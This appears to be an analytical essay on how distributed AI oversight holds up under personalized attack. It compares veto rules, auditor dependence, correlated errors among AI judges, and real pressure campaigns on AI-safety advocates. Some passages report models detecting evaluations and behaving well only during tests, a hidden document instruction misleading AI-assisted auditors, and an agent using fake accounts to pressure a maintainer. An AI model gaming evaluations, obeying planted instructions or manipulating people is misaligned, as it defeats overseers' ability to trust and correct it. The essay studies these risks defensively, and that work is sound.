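| EU rules for general-purpose models | The AI Office investigates, and the Commission can restrict a model | The model stays on the market |
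| EU rules for high-risk systems | Any one national authority can restrict a system at home; the Commission settles objections | One country's restriction spreads to the others after three months |
| Whistleblower protections | Any one employee can report a danger | A report leads to no action |

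## How would distributed AI oversight hold up under personalized attack?

Under most American arrangements for overseeing frontier models, a release goes ahead if the overseers do nothing. Someone who wants a dangerous model released may therefore succeed by overloading the overseers with paperwork or driving them to resign, without having to fool or bribe anyone.

How well a group of overseers withstands personalized attack depends on how their decisions combine. In one design, any overseer can halt a release. In another, all of them must approve it first. Both give every overseer a veto, but an overseer who doesn't answer allows the release in the first design and blocks it in the second. In a third design, each regulator governs only its own territory.

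### Three auditors and the rule for silence

Suppose three auditors review a new model. An attacker has a 10% chance of deceiving any given auditor and a 20% chance of silencing that auditor through flooding, a lawsuit or threats. That leaves a 70% chance that the auditor does the job properly. What happens to one auditor doesn't affect the others.

| What the attacker wants | Any auditor can halt, and silence counts as consent | All must approve, and silence blocks |
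|---|---|---|
| To get a dangerous model released | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| To delay a safe model, by silencing auditors | 0% | 49% |
| To delay a safe model, by silencing or fooling them | 27% | 66% |

If all three auditors must approve, the attacker can get a dangerous model released only by fooling all three, which has a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of happening. If silence counts as consent, each auditor fails to object 30% of the time, so all three fail to object 2.7% of the time. But requiring explicit approval from all three makes it easy to delay a safe model, because the attacker only has to silence one auditor.

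Whether an auditor's silence blocks a release or counts as consent can matter as much as the number of auditors. Two auditors whose silence blocks a release let a dangerous model through 1% of the time, which makes them safer than three whose silence counts as consent. If silence counts as consent, it would take six auditors to bring the risk below 0.1%.

AI is likely to raise the chance of silencing an auditor more than the chance of fooling one, because an attacker can flood auditors without convincing them of anything. If the chance of silencing each auditor rises to 50%, a dangerous model gets past three auditors 22% of the time when silence counts as consent. When silence counts as an objection, that risk stays at 0.1%, but an attacker can delay a safe model 88% of the time by silencing at least one auditor.

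Substitutes can reduce both problems. Suppose silence blocks a release, but a substitute with the same weaknesses replaces any auditor who misses the deadline. The chance of a delay through silence falls from 49% to 12%, while the chance of releasing a dangerous model rises only from 0.1% to 0.17%. The substitutes have to be ready in advance, and the attacker shouldn't know who they are.

Neither rule does much to stop an attacker from discrediting an audit. Instead of trying to influence the decision, the attacker can publish a forged email suggesting that the company bribed one auditor. Election officials can answer such a story by recounting paper ballots in front of observers, but auditors often can't publish their evidence because it contains trade secrets or details that would help hackers.

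### Regulators with separate territories

Dividing oversight by territory works best for rules on how people use AI. American courts already divide it by state for software that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that no single failure can compromise the whole country, because states choose their own tools and rules. But no one monitors the tools across states, and states don't share data on how well the tools work. An attacker who captured one state's regulator would gain nothing in other states, but the same fault could appear in twenty states without anyone noticing.

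A frontier model is harder to confine to one state. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, one lenient regulator can make it available to everyone. If each of 50 state regulators has an independent 5% chance of being captured, there is a 92% chance that at least one is captured. If the developer instead keeps the model on its own servers, the strictest large state may set the terms for the whole country. An attacker who wants looser terms can then concentrate on California and New York.

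Giving regulators separate territories limits paralysis, because one silent regulator doesn't stop the others from acting. But it also makes them easier to discredit. When two regulators reach opposite conclusions about the same model, at least one looks incompetent or corrupt, even if both were honest.

### Who would attack

A developer usually wants its own model released, so it benefits when silence counts as consent. A rival company may instead gain from a delay. A large company would take a serious risk by sending forged emails or threats, but it can apply pressure lawfully through contracts, job offers, lawsuits and campaign money.

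A foreign government that wants to slow American developers would also prefer a rule that silence blocks a release. It may care more about stealing secrets, in which case the decision rule doesn't matter. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan, 2022) generally favors decentralization but warns that every additional participant who receives dangerous information could leak it. If five auditing bodies each have an independent 5% chance of a breach, the chance that at least one leaks is 23%.

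Even a private group with little money could flood a whistleblower channel with false reports, because anyone can write to one. Two thousand plausible reports would cost about $60 at three cents each, and reading them for an hour apiece would take one person a working year. The office can't easily demand identification from people it has promised anonymity.

The AI system under review differs from the other attackers because every auditor has to deal with it. Rost notes that recent models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behavior, and that access to a model's internal workings and training records doesn't solve the problem. If a model behaves well only during tests, three auditors running similar tests will all reach the same wrong conclusion. In an earlier paper, *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), Rost argues that normally independent checks start to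 fail together when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because every check depends on the overseers' ability to understand the system. This argument is theoretical and concerns superintelligent systems, but current models' ability to recognize tests is a mild version of the same problem.

### Auditors who depend on the same companies

Under the White House accord, each developer hires its own auditor. There are only six signatories, so a few auditing firms may all depend on the same clients. In the bribe-and-threat model, the company's punishment is to end the auditor's contract, and it loses almost nothing by doing so if another auditor is available. The company may not need to make the threat, because every auditor knows who pays it.

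*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and using standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping for a favorable auditor. People moving between companies and auditing firms would have to wait before starting the new job. A separate body would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who audits the AI auditors, though Desai's firm sells AI assurance services.

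Auditors would still depend on the company for evidence even if someone else paid them. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say that an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. If a company gave three auditors the same misleading records today, their agreement would be weak evidence that their conclusions were correct.

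The auditors also come from a small profession. *Frontier AI Auditing* has 48 contributors, several from organizations that already test frontier models, such as METR and Apollo Research. A shared view of good practice makes audits more consistent, but every firm will probably miss whatever that view leaves out. Impersonation is also easier in a small profession, because a message that seems to come from a colleague at another firm is more believable.

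### Auditors who use the same AI models

Auditors will probably need AI to read their evidence, because a developer can produce far more records than people can check. If they all use the same model, one hidden instruction in a document could mislead all of them. In the three-auditor example, a 5% chance of such a shared failure would raise the risk of releasing a dangerous model from 0.1% to 5.1% if all must approve, and from 2.7% to 7.6% if silence counts as consent. The shared failure would add more risk than counting silence as consent does.

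Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. The researchers estimate the number of independent judges that *n* judges are worth as

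*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. With three judges and a correlation of 0.56, the answer is 1.4. On a second set of comparisons, the three judges' majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less than their individual average of 71%.

Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on the first set of comparisons, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%. The small models made the panel more diverse, but they were wrong too often for that to help much.

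Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two reviewers have error rates of 10% and 5%, the chance that both are wrong is 0.5% when their errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.25, about the average for the models' written answers, it is 2.1%. It can't exceed 5%, the better reviewer's error rate, however much the errors overlap. The correlation fell when Gorbett and colleagues paired models from different families. Shared mistakes fell from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims by one method, but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% by another.

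Earlier findings differ on how much sharing a developer matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors between models from the same developer, whereas Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among the leading models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by older models from three companies and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This higher correlation makes a human reader who checks some of the evidence without AI more valuable than another AI reader from a different company.

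Auditors can also look for shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error. The check misses the more dangerous case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

None of these experiments involved a safety audit or an attacker. An attacker could look for cases where the models fail together, so their failures may overlap more in a real attack.

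### Different methods and clear responsibility

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) propose dividing the oversight of financial AI among controls attached to each model, units inside each firm, government regulators and independent auditors. They argue that a single central layer creates a point of failure, so their units would differ from the start, using different designs, suppliers and sources of data and ranging from simple fixed rules to AI agents.

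One auditor could test a frontier AI model while another examines the developer's records and a third interviews its staff. An attacker would then need three different deceptions. But the auditors would be less likely to catch each other's mistakes, because they would not be examining the same evidence.

The finance proposal also has its own shared points of failure. It calls for libraries of standard components and would let regulators send compulsory updates to many firms at once. A flaw in a popular component, or an intruder who could send updates, might affect the whole system. Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the framework with earlier research on market manipulation but haven't tested it as a whole.

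Several overseers may also each assume that another is handling a problem. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear plants can reduce security if the guards share a mistake, leave the work to each other, or make people feel safe enough to take greater risks. A simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. An AI developer might similarly take more risks because it expects three auditors to catch any problem.

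In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in teams of AI agents. In one task, either a single agent or a team of nine built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to do both. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was much smaller with some other models. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's team did only slightly worse than the single agent.

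In the sepsis task, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system, notice harm and try to fix it. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Having the agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did telling each one that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was a written safety specification together with a safety lead who could change any part of the system.

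The study used only Anthropic's models, and its agents were building software under one manager, with nobody attacking them. Regulators are separate bodies that may distrust each other. Even so, the study suggests that sharing information and reviewing each other's reports may not be enough, and that one body should be responsible for asking whether anyone has checked the whole system. That body would be an obvious target, so it shouldn't be able to cancel another overseer's objection. Otherwise, an attacker who captured it would capture the rest.

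### Pressure on AI overseers so far

Documented pressure on people who try to oversee AI has mostly been lawful and expensive. There seems to be no public report of an AI-made personalized attack on an AI auditor or regulator. The closest case is the British security test in which an agent used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticized it. One was Encode, which had three full-time employees and had worked on California's SB 53. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reports that a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. The subpoena asked for his private communications about the bill, which was still before the legislature. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, said OpenAI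 had in effect demanded a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the company's restructuring.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company was gathering evidence in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was working with Encode. He also said that delivery by a sheriff was standard procedure and that OpenAI hadn't opposed SB 53, only submitted "comments for harmonization with other standards", The Decoder reported. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that the lawsuit was a pretext for intimidating critics.

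The bill became law despite the subpoenas. Encode refused to hand over documents, and by October Calvin had heard nothing more, but he called that period the most stressful of his career. At least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, and some reported that insurers had refused them coverage, according to the news aggregator Particle News. A group of three people can't easily work without insurance, so even an unsuccessful legal demand could stop its work.

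OpenAI had also asked California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined certain international frameworks. That would have reduced duplicate paperwork, but California would have relied on the other body's judgment instead of checking the companies itself.

The largest campaign was against Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent about $8 million against him. The group said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead, and it called Bores the candidate of Anthropic and its investors, according to Newsday (2026). Groups that favor stricter rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to help him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI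 waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had supported the RAISE Act and promised to pursue the same AI agenda. It's hard to tell whether the spending against Bores mattered, because Lasher was already the favorite and a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg helped him. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) didn't take the result as a sign that future candidates would back away from AI safety.

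Spending $8 million against each of the country's roughly 7,400 state legislators would cost about $59 billion, while sending each a tailored email would cost about $220. An expensive campaign can reach only a few people, but it makes the next threat believable. Because it is public, opponents can spend money in reply and judges can limit a subpoena. A cheap automated attack can reach everyone and may be anonymous, so it is better suited to paralyzing or discrediting people than to making an example of someone.

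The two kinds of pressure may merge. If software can draft complaints, records requests and legal demands cheaply, people with far less money than OpenAI could put lawful pressure on small organizations.

### One well-protected body

Cheap attacks strengthen the case for a single national overseer. It could afford security experts, lawyers and trained deputies that small auditing firms can't, and it couldn't leave the work to another overseer. Fewer people would hold dangerous secrets. If such a body had a 1% chance of a breach, it would be far safer than five bodies that together had a 23% chance of at least one breach.

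The comparison is closer for decisions. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of fooling the central body and a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent auditors, who must all approve a release. The chance of fooling all three is 0.1%, so the auditors are ten times safer. But if there is more than about a 0.9% chance of a shared error that fools all three, the central body is safer. The evidence on AI judges and shared sources suggests that it would be difficult to keep that risk so low.

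However, a single oversight body is worth a great deal of effort to attack. If a false approval is worth $100 million to an attacker, a 1% chance of success justifies spending up to $1 million on one attempt. An attacker with that budget wouldn't need cheap automated messages and could take years to win over one employee, as Jia Tan did with the maintainer of XZ.

The government that protects a central body can also put pressure on it. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration directed Anthropic to shut off two of its models to users abroad for national security reasons. That order may have been justified, but it shows how directly one government can intervene. The head of a national AI agency would be easier to pressure than a county clerk if the president could dismiss the agency head but not the clerk.

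The pooled protection that suits small election offices could also suit auditors. A national team could secure the evidence, guard the auditors' accounts and pay for their lawyers, while several bodies kept the power to object. The team shouldn't be able to alter the auditors' findings.

### What carries over from elections and local government

Basic security measures carry over to AI oversight almost unchanged. AI auditors need security keys, limited access and a second channel for confirming unusual requests, because expertise in AI doesn't make people immune to forged email. The people who clicked in Braunschweig included researchers. The lessons about shared suppliers also apply, whether the supplier provides email or the AI model that reads the evidence.

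Other lessons don't apply to AI oversight because there are so few auditors. Capturing a majority of three auditors is much easier than capturing a majority of ten thousand election offices. Obscurity also never protected auditors of frontier models, since the secrets they hold would justify an attack by hand. Cheap personalization changes more for the people around them, such as state legislators, small nonprofits and employees who might report a danger. However, it is affordable to protect a few dozen auditors properly, unlike every mayor in Mexico.

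AI auditors are harder to replace than election clerks. An election office can often promote a deputy, but few people can test a frontier model, so driving out five auditors might do more damage than driving out fifty clerks. This shortage also weakens the plan for substitute auditors.

Auditors aren't elected, so nobody can defeat them with campaign spending, although money can still influence the legislators who write their rules. But they also have no voters to appeal to when a company or a president attacks them, and they lack the detailed law that helped courts defend California's election officials. An auditor who judges a model too dangerous applies much vaguer standards, so a judge would find it harder to tell whether the auditor was brave, mistaken or captured.

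Elections have fixed legal deadlines, so the rules can't let a silent official hold up a result for long. Developers can postpone a model's release, although doing so may cost them a great deal of money and help their rivals. A rule that silence blocks approval is therefore more practical for AI oversight than for elections. It is also more necessary, because no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas officials can recount paper ballots after a mistake.
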